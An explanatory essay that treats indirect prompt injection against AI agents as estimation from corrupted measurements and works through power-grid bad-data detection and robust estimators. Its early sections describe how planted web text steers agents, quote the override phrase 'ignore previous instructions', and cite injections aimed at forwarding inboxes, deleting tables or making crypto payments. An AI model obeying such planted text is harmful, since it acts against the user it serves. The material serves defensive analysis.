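# Indirect prompt injection as estimation from corrupted measurements

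## State estimation and indirect prompt injection, side by side

State estimation means inferring the condition of a system that can't be observed directly from measurements of it. Engineers have applied it to power grids since the early 1970s. Meters fail, and attackers may tamper with them, so engineers have since developed ways to detect readings that cannot be right. Indirect prompt injection is a much newer problem that affects AI agents, which are language models that call tools, read the results and act for a user. An agent reads web pages, emails and documents from strangers, any of whom can plant text there to make it do something the user never asked for.

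Grid operators and agents both have to draw conclusions from sources, some of which may be false. Grid engineers check meters against one another. An agent could in principle check its pages and emails in the same way, but the grid methods rest on assumptions about meters that web pages may not satisfy. The two literatures have developed separately. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) studies a language-model agent that relies on a grid's state estimate, but it does not translate either field's methods into the other's terms. The correspondence between the fields is therefore an analogy, and it holds only to the extent that an agent's sources satisfy the assumptions made about meters.

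### How a control center infers the state of its grid

The lines of a power grid meet at junctions called buses. Grid operators need to know the voltage at every bus, including its magnitude and its angle (the timing of its alternating cycle relative to a reference point). Those voltages and the network's layout determine how much power flows along each line. In *Power System Static-State Estimation, Part I*, Schweppe and Wildes (1970) defined the full set of voltages as the state of the grid and described the estimator as an algorithm that turns "redundant meter readings and other available information" into an estimate of that state.

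Meters at substations and other important points measure quantities such as the power flowing along a line or entering the network at a bus, and they transmit the numbers to a control center. Software there works backwards from the readings to the state. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, give the relation between the two in its simplest, linear form:

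z = Hx + e

Here x is the list of unknown state variables and z is the list of readings. H, the measurement model, is a table of known numbers with one row for each meter, and each row gives what that meter should read in any given state. Engineers have H before any reading arrives because it comes from the physics of electricity and the wiring of the network. The noise, e, is the small random error that even a working meter makes. The relation between voltages and power flows is not actually linear, but engineers often use the linear approximation because the full calculation is slow and sometimes fails to reach a solution.

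In an invented example, one power line enters a junction and two leave it, and the task is to estimate the flows on the two outgoing lines. (A real estimator would solve for voltages, but the logic is the same.) The meters on those lines read 60 and 40 megawatts. With two readings for two unknowns, the estimate is 60 and 40, and nothing in the data would reveal a broken meter. Under the measurement model, a third meter on the incoming line should read the sum of the outgoing flows, about 100 megawatts, ignoring losses. If it reads 130, at least one of the three meters is wrong.

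The extra meter supplies redundancy, which means more measurements than the state requires. Engineers usually combine readings that disagree by using weighted least squares. They choose the state that minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual readings, giving more weight to the more accurate meters. For three equally accurate meters, the result is 70 and 50 megawatts, which predicts 120 on the incoming line. Each reading then differs from its prediction by 10 megawatts. This difference, the actual reading minus the predicted one, is the residual. If the meters are normally accurate to within one megawatt, residuals of 10 are a sign that something is wrong, but because they are equal in size here, they don't show which meter is at fault. Real networks have more redundancy. The largest test system that Liu and colleagues use has 300 buses and 1,122 meters, nearly four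 readings for each unknown angle, and with that much redundancy, statistical tests on the residuals can often identify the bad reading.

Grid operators' decisions depend partly on the state estimate. Operators monitor and control the grid with software called an energy management system (EMS). According to *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021), from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's grid, the state estimate is meant to give other programs a consistent starting point. One of these programs is contingency analysis, which predicts what would happen if, say, a particular line failed. Operators then act on the prediction, for instance by raising a generator's output.

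Grid operators can make serious mistakes when their picture of the grid is false. The blackout of August 14, 2003 struck an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. That afternoon, the alarm software in an Ohio control room had stopped working without the operators' knowledge. A neighboring utility called to report, correctly, that a line between the two systems had tripped and reclosed. The call gave the control room a second source of information, but the Ohio operator, who had no alarm for the event, dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant and did not follow up the discrepancy.

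### How planted text reaches an agent

A plain language model takes one input and produces one output. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that also keeps track of a task over many turns, plans a sequence of steps and changes things in the world through its tools.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book the cheaper of two hotels. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks the agent's typical cycle into six steps. The agent receives the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. It may fetch material from a database and reason about what to do next. It then writes a tool call, such as a web search, and other software executes the call. The result is added to the context, the text that the model reads at every step, and the cycle starts again.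 By the time the agent is ready to book, its context holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and several web pages by people neither of them knows.

Wang and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to that shared context. An ordinary program receives different kinds of input through separate channels, but an agent keeps everything in one memory. Markers divide the user's request from the tool outputs, but the model processes it all as a single sequence of text. Nothing enforces the difference in trust, so the model can treat a sentence on a hotel's web page as if the user had written it.

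Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the user was the one trying to override a model's instructions. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once a model retrieves outside material, the distinction between data and instructions blurs, and a third party can remotely attack someone else's session. They showed that text on a web page, invisible to a human visitor, could steer Bing's chat sidebar, which then ran on GPT-4, when a user opened the page. An attacker can leave such text on a website or in a code repository for a model to retrieve, or email it to an assistant that reads the inbox. The planted text can be very short if it only has to make the model fetch longer instructions from somewhere else.

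The weakness has outlasted the products in those demonstrations. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns against treating it as a technical problem to solve and leave behind.

### How common it is on the live web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. They looked for 3,963 telltale phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", then checked the matches with a partly manual procedure, because many pages with such phrases are tutorials or articles about prompt injection. Fewer than half of the matches passed this check, leaving 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or roughly eight pages per million.

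This is a lower bound, since a search for known phrases misses unusual wording. The count also covers more than attacks. In about 80 percent of cases, the site's operator had put the text there. Khodayari and colleagues raised the total to 15,387 by adding finds from two services that scan internet-connected machines. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers, apparently meant to spoil the output of automated scrapers. Thousands of other injections were meant to stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, or to trick a bot into revealing itself. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets. About 70 percent of the injections were in parts of a page that a browser never displays.

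Most of this text does not work well. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarized pages that contained it. Compliance peaked at 8 percent, for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent when the page kept its structure. These figures describe mostly crude text that isn't aimed at any particular model. An attacker targeting a specific agent can write something better and needs to place it only where that agent will look, so the average over the whole web is a poor guide to that risk. Malicious injections also appear to be increasing. Google scanned several editions of the same archive and found 32 percent more of them in February 2026 than in November 2025, though they were still unsophisticated.

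### The correspondence

The table pairs the parts of state estimation with their nearest equivalents for an agent and illustrates each with the hotel booking.

| State estimation | An agent reading untrusted sources | Booking the cheaper hotel |
|---|---|---|
| State: the unknown voltages | The facts on which the answer or action depends | The nightly price of each hotel |
| Meter | Source: a website, a sender of email, a tool | The hotel's own site, two booking sites |
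| Reading: a number | The text that the source supplies | A page that lists a room at $140 |
| Measurement model: what each meter should read in a given state | The bearing of a text on the question: what a source should contain if a given answer is true | If the price is $140, all three sites should list about $140 |
| Residual: the reading minus what the estimated state implies | A contradiction between a text and the answer the agent has settled on | One site lists $90 |
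| Estimator: the calculation that turns readings into a state | The agent, whose language model turns texts into an answer | The model that compares the prices |

Noise also has an equivalent in the innocent differences between sources. One site may include tax and another leave it out, or a page may be a day old. A five-dollar gap between two listings is no more a sign of tampering than a small residual in a power line measurement.

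### False beliefs and unwanted actions

Planted text can harm the user in two ways, and only the first is clearly an estimation error. If a page gives a false price and the agent books the more expensive of two hotels, the agent has formed a false belief that another price list could have exposed. A page can also contain an instruction to forward the user's inbox to an outside address. An agent that complies may still have both hotel prices right. The instruction makes no claim about hotels, so no other page contradicts it, and there is no residual to examine.

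Greshake and colleagues included both harms in their 2023 list of threats. Their category of manipulated content covers false summaries, suppressed facts and disinformation. They also described the theft of private data, intrusion into connected systems, and emails that make an assistant send the same injection to other people. Both harms have examples on the live web. Khodayari and colleagues found 541 injections, all on one host, that present the page as the authoritative source on its subject and order the reader to trust no other, which is an attack on cross-checking. Other injections contained commands to delete database tables. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

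The two harms can also occur together, as when an agent pays a fraudulent invoice because it falsely believes the invoice came from the user's landlord. Much depends on whether the agent treats the planted text as an instruction (instruction injection) or as trusted data, such as a sender's name, while still pursuing the user's task (data injection).

On a power grid, a false reading does damage by distorting the estimate that people or programs act on. Liu and colleagues note that control center staff usually take part in the decision and that experienced operators may spot an anomaly. With an agent, the same model often decides what is true and acts on it, and nobody checks the estimate in between.

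### What the grid's methods assume

Methods for coping with bad readings draw on five assumptions, though not every method needs all of them. Each assumption can be restated for an agent.

1. The measurement model is known. Engineers must be able to state what a meter would read in a given state, or a residual has no meaning. Weighted least squares presumes an exact model, and D'Antona (2016) considers that presumption far from true even of real grids. For an agent, the requirement is to know what a page ought to contain if a candidate answer were correct.

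2. The number of corrupted sources is bounded. A guarantee about an estimate usually holds only while no more than a certain number of readings are false. Many meters stand in substations, behind physical protection, so each one costs an attacker some effort. The agent's version is a limit on how many of the pages, emails and tool outputs that it retrieves for one task an attacker controls.

3. One corrupted source spoils one labeled measurement. The control center knows which meter each reading came from, and tampering with one meter changes one entry in z while the others stay as they were. Carried over to text, this means that the software around the agent can tell which words came from which source, and that text planted in one email affects only what that email contributes.

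4. A reading cannot alter the estimator. A meter supplies a number, and the software puts the number through a fixed calculation. A wrong number can produce a wrong result, but no number, however extreme, rewrites the rules of the calculation. An agent would meet this condition if the text it was weighing had no influence on how it weighed that text or any other.

5. Honest sources overlap and fail separately. The meter on the incoming line could check the other two only because it measured their sum. Its check was worth something only because a fault in one meter did not bring the same fault to the rest. Two booking sites that copy their prices from a single feed agree with each other whether the feed is right or wrong, so for this purpose they are one source.

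## How a power grid finds a bad meter

A control center can look for bad readings only after it has an estimate, because it needs one to calculate the residuals. *Bad Data Analysis for Power System State Estimation* (Handschin, Schweppe and colleagues, 1975) divides the work into four operations: hypothesize, estimate, detect and identify. The software assumes a structure for the network, which gives it H. It then finds the state that best fits the readings, tests whether the remaining misfit is too large, and looks for the reading responsible. These tests are for readings that are wrong but plausible, because software filters out physically impossible ones beforehand. *Anomaly Detection in Power System State Estimation* (2023) gives the example of a negative voltage magnitude.

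In an invented example, two unknowns, x1 and x2, have true values of 2 and 1. Meter 1 measures x1, meter 2 measures x2, meter 3 measures x1 − x2 and meter 4 measures x1 + x2. Each meter's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, so about two-thirds of its readings fall within 0.5 of the correct value. The noise happens to be zero this time, so working meters would read 2, 1, 1 and 3. Meter 3 is faulty and reads 4.

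### Fitting a state to the readings

Weighted least squares gives every candidate state a score, J:

J(x) = Σ [(actual reading − predicted reading) / standard deviation]²

The sum runs over all the meters, and dividing by the standard deviation gives the accurate ones their extra weight. The estimate is the state with the lowest J. In the linear case a formula gives it directly, which Liu and colleagues write as

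x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where x̂ is the estimate and W is a table that holds each meter's weight, one divided by the square of its standard deviation. With the full, nonlinear equations, the software repeats a calculation of this kind, correcting the estimate each time until it stops moving.

The four meters are equally accurate, so the formula reduces to two averages. The estimate of x1 is (z1 + z3 + z4)/3 = (2 + 4 + 3)/3 = 3. The estimate of x2 is (z2 − z3 + z4)/3 = (1 − 4 + 3)/3 = 0.

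| Meter | Measures | Correct reading | Actual reading | Predicted from (3, 0) | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | x2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | x1 − x2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | x1 + x2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

One bad meter has moved both estimates away from their true values. It is also fairly hard to spot, since its residual is no larger than those of meters 1 and 2. The true state, (2, 1), fits these readings worse than the false one, (3, 0). J is 36 at the true state, all of it from meter 3, and only 12 at the false one. Squaring makes one large gap add more to J than several small ones, so least squares spreads the error across the meters.

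### Testing whether anything is wrong

To judge whether 12 is large, engineers compare it with the values of J that noise alone would produce. If they knew the true state, each working meter would add about 1 to J on average, so J would average about m, the number of meters. They have only an estimate of the state, and least squares adjusts its n unknowns to make J as small as possible, which lowers the average to m − n, the degrees of freedom. If the noise follows a bell curve and each meter's error is independent of the others, J follows a chi-square distribution with that many degrees of freedom, and engineers can look up how often noise alone would push J past any given value.

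With four meters and two unknowns, there are two degrees of freedom, so the 95 percent threshold for J is 5.99. Noise alone pushes J above that threshold in one healthy set of readings in twenty, which causes a false alarm. Noise would produce a J of 12 or more in only about one set in 400, so the software reports that at least one reading is bad.

Utilities still use this test. Oracle's *Bad Data Detection*, a page from the documentation for its state estimation software, gives an example with 500 degrees of freedom and a threshold of about 553, so a J of 480 passes and a J of 610 fails. The test has only an upper limit. *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026) does not test for unusually low values because bad data inflate the residuals. A set of false readings that are perfectly consistent with each other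 would therefore pass.

### Finding which meter is at fault

The chi-square test applies to the readings as a whole, so it can't locate the fault. In the example, the raw residuals can't locate it either, because meters 1, 2 and 3 are tied. A gap of 1 is more surprising on some meters than on others, and this difference breaks the tie.

When a meter is wrong, the estimate moves part of the way toward its reading, and the meter's residual shows only the rest of the error. Handschin and colleagues collected these proportions in the residual sensitivity matrix, which engineers can compute from H and the weights without any readings. In the example, the residuals of meters 1 and 2 each show two-thirds of that meter's own error. The residuals of meters 3 and 4 show only one-third, because those meters depend on both unknowns and so affect the estimate more. Meter 3 was wrong by 3, so its residual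 is 1.

Ordinary noise shrinks in the same way, so the residuals of meters 3 and 4 normally vary less than those of meters 1 and 2. Their standard deviation is 0.5 × √(1/3), about 0.29, compared with 0.5 × √(2/3), about 0.41. Dividing the size of each residual by its standard deviation gives the normalized residual, which is 2.45, 2.45, 3.46 and 0 for meters 1 to 4. Only meter 3 is now above 3. *Normalized Deleted Residual Test for Identifying Interacting Bad Data* (Salehi Dobakhshari, Terzija and Azizi, 2022) gives 3 as the usual threshold.

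Handschin and colleagues proved that if only one reading is bad, and its error is large enough that ordinary noise doesn't matter, no other meter can have a higher normalized residual than the bad one. This is because every other meter's normalized residual equals the bad meter's multiplied by the strength of the correlation between the two residuals, which can't exceed 1. For meters 1 and 3, the strength of that correlation is about 0.71, which is 2.45 divided by 3.46.

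The software then removes meter 3 and estimates again from the remaining readings, 2, 1 and 3. The new estimate is (2, 1) and J is zero, so the remaining readings pass. If they had failed, the software would have removed the next suspect and tried again. Schweppe and colleagues proposed this loop in 1970. Handschin and colleagues also described a grouped version that removes several of the largest residuals at once, then puts the readings back one at a time until the alarm returns. Later methods correct a bad reading instead of discarding it, which helps where meters are scarce. In the example, meter 3's residual of 1 is one-third of its error, so the error must be 3 and the corrected reading is 1.

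In a large network, the chi-square test can miss a single bad reading because the noise of hundreds of good meters hides the error in the total. In Oracle's case with 500 degrees of freedom, J averages 500 when nothing is wrong, so a lone error would typically have to add about 53 to reach the threshold. That takes a normalized residual above 7, while the largest normalized residual test flags a reading at 3. Handschin and colleagues found that neither test was consistently better when several readings were bad, and recommended running a pair of tests and treating a failure of either as an alarm. By default, Oracle's software checks individual readings only after the chi-square test has failed, but utilities can set it to compute the normalized residuals every time.

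### What redundancy buys

Identifying the bad meter depends on having spare meters. Without meter 4, the readings are 2, 1 and 4. The estimate is again (3, 0) and J is still 12, above the new threshold of 3.84 for one degree of freedom, so the software detects an error. But the three normalized residuals are all 3.46. Removing meter 1 gives the state (5, 1), removing meter 2 gives (2, −2), and removing meter 3 gives (2, 1). Each state fits the two remaining readings exactly, so no further analysis of the same readings could show which is correct.

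With only two meters, the residuals no longer reveal a bad reading. Meters 1 and 3 alone give the state (2, −2), which reproduces both readings exactly. Some state would fit any pair of readings exactly, so the residuals are always zero. Each meter is now a critical measurement, meaning that part of the state cannot be determined without it, so no other reading can check it. The normalized residual of such a meter is zero divided by zero. Oracle's software flags a measurement as bad when the variance it computes is too small to divide by.

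*Computing Critical k-tuples in Power Networks* (2012) calls critical measurements weak points in networks that otherwise have enough meters. Groups of measurements can also be critical. Any two of the three meters above form a critical pair, because losing both would leave one unknown undetermined.

The same counting applies to an agent looking up one hotel's nightly price. A single listing is a critical measurement. If two listings disagree, the agent can tell that there is an error but not where it is. A third listing can show which one is wrong if it is independent of the other two. An agent that reads ten pages about the hotel still has only one source for the price if only one page gives it.

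Handschin and colleagues similarly argued that a grid's overall ratio of meters to unknowns matters less than its local redundancy, which they calculated from only the measurements and unknowns at one bus and at buses up to two switchyards away. Their test network had 25 buses and 115 measurements for 49 unknowns, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. Even so, an error in one line's power reading had to reach 20 megawatts, ten times the meter's standard deviation, before the chi-square test had a 90 percent chance of detecting it. An undetected error of that size would put the estimated flow on the line off by about 11 megawatts. The four-meter example has the same weakness. If meter 3 were wrong by 2 instead of 3, J would be 5.33, the set would pass the test, and both unknowns would be off by two-thirds.

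Engineers can often solve this problem by buying more measuring devices. Liu and colleagues describe work by Chen and Abur (2006), who used phasor measurement units, devices that take precisely synchronized readings, to turn critical measurements into redundant ones. Redundancy is harder to achieve in the local distribution networks that carry power to customers. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (Sayghe, Hu and colleagues, 2020) notes that these networks have fewer metering points, and that engineers commonly fill the gaps with load forecasts and historical data. These substitutes make an estimate possible, but a forecast of normal conditions is weak evidence that an unusual meter reading is wrong.

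### When the model is wrong

Because the predictions come from H, an error in H can look like an error in a meter. Suppose an installer has connected meter 3 backward. The meter works and reads x2 − x1, which is −1, but the software still predicts the reading as x1 − x2. The estimate becomes (1.33, 1.67), which reverses the order of the two unknowns. J is 5.33, below the threshold, so the alarm does not go off. A larger mismatch would have set it off, but the normalized residuals would then have pointed to a meter that was not faulty.

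Real grids have versions of this problem too. *Anomaly Detection in Power System State Estimation* describes line impedances that drift from their recorded values in extreme weather, and line outages that are never reported to the software that maps the network. An unrecorded outage is especially troublesome because it makes several correct readings look wrong at once, in consistent ways. Engineers have extended residual tests to catch such errors, but these tests rely on a detailed physical model that is mostly right. An agent has no comparable model of what each web page should contain.

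The rate of one false alarm in twenty also requires meter errors to follow a bell curve, but studies of phasor measurement units have found large errors more often than a bell curve predicts. Engineers can adjust the thresholds to account for this, although the method is much harder to repair when meters fail together.

### Several bad meters at once

Two bad meters are often no harder to deal with than one if they are far apart. In Handschin and colleagues' network, 43 percent of an error in one line's reading appeared in that reading's own residual, and only about 0.01 percent appeared in the residual of a distant measurement, so the software could treat errors in the two places as separate problems.

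Errors in nearby meters can interact, meaning that the residuals of the bad meters are strongly correlated. Suppose meters 1 and 3 in the four-meter example both read 3 too high, so the readings are 5, 1, 4 and 3. Least squares now gives (4, 0). J is still 12, so the alarm correctly goes off. But the normalized residuals are 2.45, 2.45, 0 and 3.46, and the largest belongs to meter 4, which is working. The software removes meter 4 and estimates again. The remaining readings fit the state (5, 1) exactly, so J falls to zero and the process ends with a wrong estimate.

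Engineers call this masking when bad readings escape notice and swamping when a good reading looks bad. Both happen here because the errors conform, or agree with each other. Meters 1 and 3 both depend on x1, and both are wrong by exactly the amount that a higher x1 would explain. Meter 2 is accurate but measures only x2, so it can't reveal an error in x1. Only meter 4's reading contradicts the false state, so the test treats it as the outlier.

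Salehi Dobakhshari and colleagues show the same failure in a network with three buses and six meters. One bad meter measures the power entering the network at a bus, and the other measures the flow on a line from that bus. Both readings are too high by the same amount, so the power at the bus still appears to balance. A good meter at the far end of the line gets the largest normalized residual, 5.81, compared with 5.56 for one of the bad meters. The test can also fail when the errors don't match this closely. They cite an analysis of pairs of interacting errors in which the test flagged a good meter for 10 percent of the possible combinations.

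Such pairs have ordinary causes. Handschin and colleagues mention switchyards that send all their measurements over one communication channel, and power meters that share a transformer. A fault in the shared part corrupts every reading that passes through it. An attacker can also choose errors that agree, and one who controls enough meters can avoid raising J at all.

Several remedies exist for accidental cases. Salehi Dobakhshari and colleagues temporarily set aside one suspect reading at a time and recompute the normalized residuals, which breaks the agreement between a pair of bad readings. In their three-bus network, setting aside one bad meter raises the other's normalized residual to 7.70, higher than the wrongly suspected meter's in any trial. The method assumes that bad readings interact only in pairs. Hypothesis testing identification starts with a set of suspect readings and rules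 out the good ones, but it can fail if a masked bad reading is missing from the initial set. Other estimators limit the effect of bad readings during the fit and need no removal step. Despite its known failures, the largest normalized residual test was still the most popular way to identify bad data in practice when Salehi Dobakhshari and colleagues wrote in 2022.

Handschin and colleagues expected that some combinations of errors would always require an almost exhaustive search. In a published discussion of their paper, three engineers from the Electricity Commission of New South Wales suggested that software should focus on raising the alarm and indicating the likely area of the fault. They thought the system operator, once alerted, was "perhaps the most competent identifier of bad data".

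## Estimators that tolerate wrong readings

The tests for bad meters all start from a least-squares fit, which the bad readings have already distorted before anyone examines the residuals. Phaniraj (1991), in *Robust State Estimation in Power Systems*, argued that this is why attempts in the early 1980s to make the tests work with several bad meters failed. A robust estimator limits how far a few wrong readings can move the result, so engineers don't have to find and delete them first.

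### The mean and the median

Suppose five meters measure the same flow and read 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62 megawatts. The mean and the median are both 60. If the last meter fails and reads 620, the mean rises to about 172, but the median stays at 60 no matter how high the faulty reading is.

The breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupted readings that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. It is one in five for the mean of five readings and three in five for their median. Rousseeuw (1984), in *Least Median of Squares Regression*, explains that no estimator can have a breakdown point much above half, because beyond that share nothing in the data distinguishes the good readings from the bad ones.

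A reading's influence is the change in the estimate when that reading is added, divided by its share of the data. Influence on the mean grows in proportion to the reading's error, without limit, but influence on the median is bounded because an extreme reading affects the median only by falling above or below it.

The median's tolerance for wrong readings makes it less precise than the mean when every meter works and the noise follows a bell curve. But a small share of noisier readings can reverse this. Phaniraj cites a calculation by the statistician John Tukey in which the median becomes more precise once about 8 percent of the readings come from a much noisier source.

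### Huber's estimator

Huber (1964), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, proposed a compromise between the mean and the median. Instead of squared residuals, Huber's M-estimator adds up a different function of the residuals, ρ, where r is a residual divided by its meter's standard deviation:

ρ(r) = r²/2 when |r| ≤ k

ρ(r) = k(|r| − k/2) when |r| > k

For residuals up to k, the penalty is quadratic, as in least squares, so ordinary noise still averages out. Beyond k, the penalty grows linearly, so a reading's influence on the estimate stops increasing. *Distributed Robust Power System State Estimation* (2012) sets k at 1.34, which keeps 95 percent of the efficiency of least squares when no reading is bad.

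In the four-meter example, where the true state is (2, 1), suppose meter 1 is wrong by 3, so the readings are 5, 1, 1 and 3. Least squares gives (3, 1). Huber's estimator, with k at 1.34, gives (2.34, 1). If meter 1 were wrong by 3,000, least squares would give (1002, 1), but Huber's estimate would still be (2.34, 1).

Huber's estimator is also fast. *PSSE Redux* (2017), a survey of power system state estimation, reports a test with a few corrupted measurements in which Huber's estimator took 1.3 milliseconds and the largest normalized residual test took 1.5. Huber's estimator was also slightly more accurate.

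### Least absolute value

As k shrinks toward zero, Huber's estimator approaches the least absolute value estimator, which picks the state with the smallest sum of |r|. For a single quantity, this is the median of the readings. Rousseeuw traces the idea to Edgeworth, who in 1887 improved on a proposal by Boscovich.

When meter 1 is wrong by 3, least absolute value recovers (2, 1) exactly. The absolute residuals at (2, 1) add up to 3, and every other state has a higher total. These totals leave out the division by the standard deviation, which is the same for every meter.

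Least absolute value handles ordinary noise poorly. It typically fits as many readings exactly as there are unknowns, so the noise in those readings goes straight into the estimate. *Boundary Defense against Cyber Threat for Power System Operation* (2019) also reports that the method can identify several bad readings directly but doesn't average out small errors. Existing solvers were also typically too slow for real-time monitoring, according to *Robust and Scalable Power System State Estimation via Composite Optimization* (2017), which offers two faster algorithms.

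Robust estimators can be only modestly more accurate than least squares. *Power System Robust State Estimation As a Layer* (2025) compares least squares with least absolute value, a robust estimator, on a simulated nine-bus network with up to 30 percent of the readings corrupted. The typical error in the voltage angles was about a fifth smaller with least absolute value.

### Leverage

In the original fault, meter 3 is wrong by 3 and reads 4. At the true state, (2, 1), the total absolute residual is 3, all of it from meter 3. At (3.5, −0.5), meters 3 and 4 fit exactly and meters 1 and 2 are each off by 1.5, so the total is also 3. Every state on the line between those two points has the same total, including the least-squares answer of (3, 0), so least absolute value can't distinguish the true state from the others. If meter 3 had even slightly more weight than the other meters, the estimate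 would be (3.5, −0.5).

A larger error doesn't make the fault more obvious. If meter 3 were wrong by 3,000, the state (1502, −1499) would tie with the true state. Huber's estimator does no better. With the error of 3, all states on the line segment between (2.67, 0.33) and (3.17, −0.17) tie, and the true state isn't among them.

Meter 3 has this pull on the estimate because of its row in H. It measures x1 − x2, so raising the estimate of x1 by 1.5 and lowering that of x2 by 1.5 fits the whole error of 3. The sum, which meter 4 measures, stays the same, and meters 1 and 2 each disagree with the new estimate by only half the error. Statisticians call this pull leverage, and a measurement whose row lies far from the others a leverage point.

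Phaniraj found that leverage points are common in power systems. Short lines are one cause because they have little impedance, so a tiny change in voltage angle changes their flow a lot. A small distortion of the state estimate is therefore enough to fit a badly wrong reading. For this reason, Mili, Phaniraj and Rousseeuw (1991), in *Least median of squares estimation in power systems*, concluded that shorter lines need extra meters.

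A simulation by Rousseeuw shows how badly leverage can distort a fit. Thirty good points lay near a line with slope 1 and intercept 2, and 20 bad points formed a cluster far to the right. Least squares gave a slope of −0.47. Huber's estimator gave practically the same answer, as did two later versions designed to limit leverage. The largest least-squares residuals belonged to good points.

Rousseeuw therefore gives least absolute value and Huber's estimator a breakdown point of zero, no better than least squares. That figure applies when a bad data point can have a false position as well as a false value. On a grid, engineers know H and only the readings go wrong, so the risk depends on which meters have leverage. Phaniraj puts the breakdown point of least absolute value at 25 percent with two unknowns and reports that it falls rapidly as the number of unknowns grows.

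### Least median of squares and the largest consistent set

Rousseeuw's least median of squares chooses the state that minimizes the median of the squared residuals instead of their sum, so nearly half the readings can be arbitrarily wrong without affecting the score. In the simulation it gave a slope of 0.97 and an intercept of 2.09, and it still worked with 26 good points and 24 bad ones.

In a small network, it matters exactly which ranked squared residual is used. For four readings and two unknowns, the most resistant version uses the third-smallest. With meter 3 wrong, that value is zero at (2, 1) and 2.25 at (3.5, −0.5), so the two points no longer tie.

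The method is inefficient on good data. Halving its random error takes about eight times as many readings, compared with four times for least squares. Rousseeuw's remedy is to find the outliers with the robust fit, then run least squares without them. A similar method, least trimmed squares, minimizes the sum of only the smallest squared residuals and is more precise.

Another approach is to find the largest set of readings that fit a single state. Irving (2008), in *Robust State Estimation Using Mixed Integer Programming*, gives each meter a tolerance based on its known accuracy and searches for the state that leaves the fewest readings outside their tolerances. When meter 3 is wrong, three readings fit (2, 1) and only two fit (3.5, −0.5), so the method selects the true state, (2, 1).

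| Estimator | Estimate if meter 1 is wrong by 3 | Estimate if meter 3 is wrong by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (3, 1) | (3, 0) |
| Huber, k = 1.34 | (2.34, 1) | Tie from (2.67, 0.33) to (3.17, −0.17) |
| Least absolute value | (2, 1) | Tie from (2, 1) to (3.5, −0.5) |
| Least median of squares | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Largest consistent set | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |

Irving tested the idea on a problem that Mili and colleagues had designed to defeat robust estimators, with five good measurements and two bad leverage points. The search rejected both bad points unless the tolerances were very wide. It also solved a problem in which three good measurements happened to line up with two bad ones, an alignment that can mislead least median of squares.

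The tolerance must be chosen carefully. In the four-meter example, with a tolerance of two standard deviations, or 1, all four readings would agree with (3, 0), and the fault in meter 3 would go unnoticed. Irving also concedes that the method does little to average out noise among the good readings and suggests following it with least squares.

### How many bad readings the best estimator can survive

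The 50 percent ceiling is reachable only when measurements cover the unknowns evenly. Cho, Chen and Ding (2009), in *Calculating the Breakdown Point of Sparse Linear Models*, give the general limit, which they credit to Mili and Coakley. Let d be the smallest number of meters whose loss would leave part of the state undetermined. Then the number of bad readings that can break even the best estimator is

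(d + 1)/2, rounded down

This limit applies to every estimator that has no built-in preference for some states over others. In the four-meter example, d is 3, because any two meters determine both unknowns. It therefore takes at least two bad readings to cause a breakdown. The conforming errors in meters 1 and 3 defeated the largest normalized residual test. They also defeat the search for the largest consistent set, because three of the four meters agree on the false state (5, 1).

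If a network contains a critical measurement, d is 1 and a single bad reading is enough to break the best estimator. Cho and colleagues describe an assembly line with 26 sensors and 12 unknowns. If the sensors had covered the unknowns evenly, breaking the best estimator would have taken eight bad readings. With the actual layout, d is 5 and three are enough.

One poorly metered area thus determines the guarantee for the whole network. Mili, Cheniae and Rousseeuw (1994), in *Robust state estimation of electric power systems*, therefore divided the grid into parts and estimated the state of each one separately. This greatly increased the number of outliers the estimators could handle and reduced the computing time.

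### The cost of searching

Least squares has a formula, and standard optimization can solve least absolute value, because in both cases every small step that improves the fit leads toward the best answer. Least median of squares and the largest consistent set lack this property, because one state may fit a group of readings well while a distant state fits a different group better, with only worse fits in between. To guarantee the best answer, the software has to compare groups of readings.

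A simple way to do this is to take every set of readings just large enough to determine the state, solve for the state, and count how many other readings agree. With four meters and two unknowns, there are only six pairs to check. When meter 3 is wrong, the three pairs without it give (2, 1), and the three pairs with it give three different states. With 40 meters and 20 unknowns, however, there are about 138 billion sets.

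Chin, Cai and Neumann (2018), in *Robust Fitting in Computer Vision*, proved that finding the largest consistent set is NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the numbers of readings and unknowns. They also ruled out efficient algorithms that come arbitrarily close to the best answer. The problem is manageable when the number of unknowns is small and fixed. Their basic method takes time proportional to the number of readings raised to the power of the number of unknowns plus two, so doubling the readings multiplies the time by 8 for one unknown and by 4,096 for ten.

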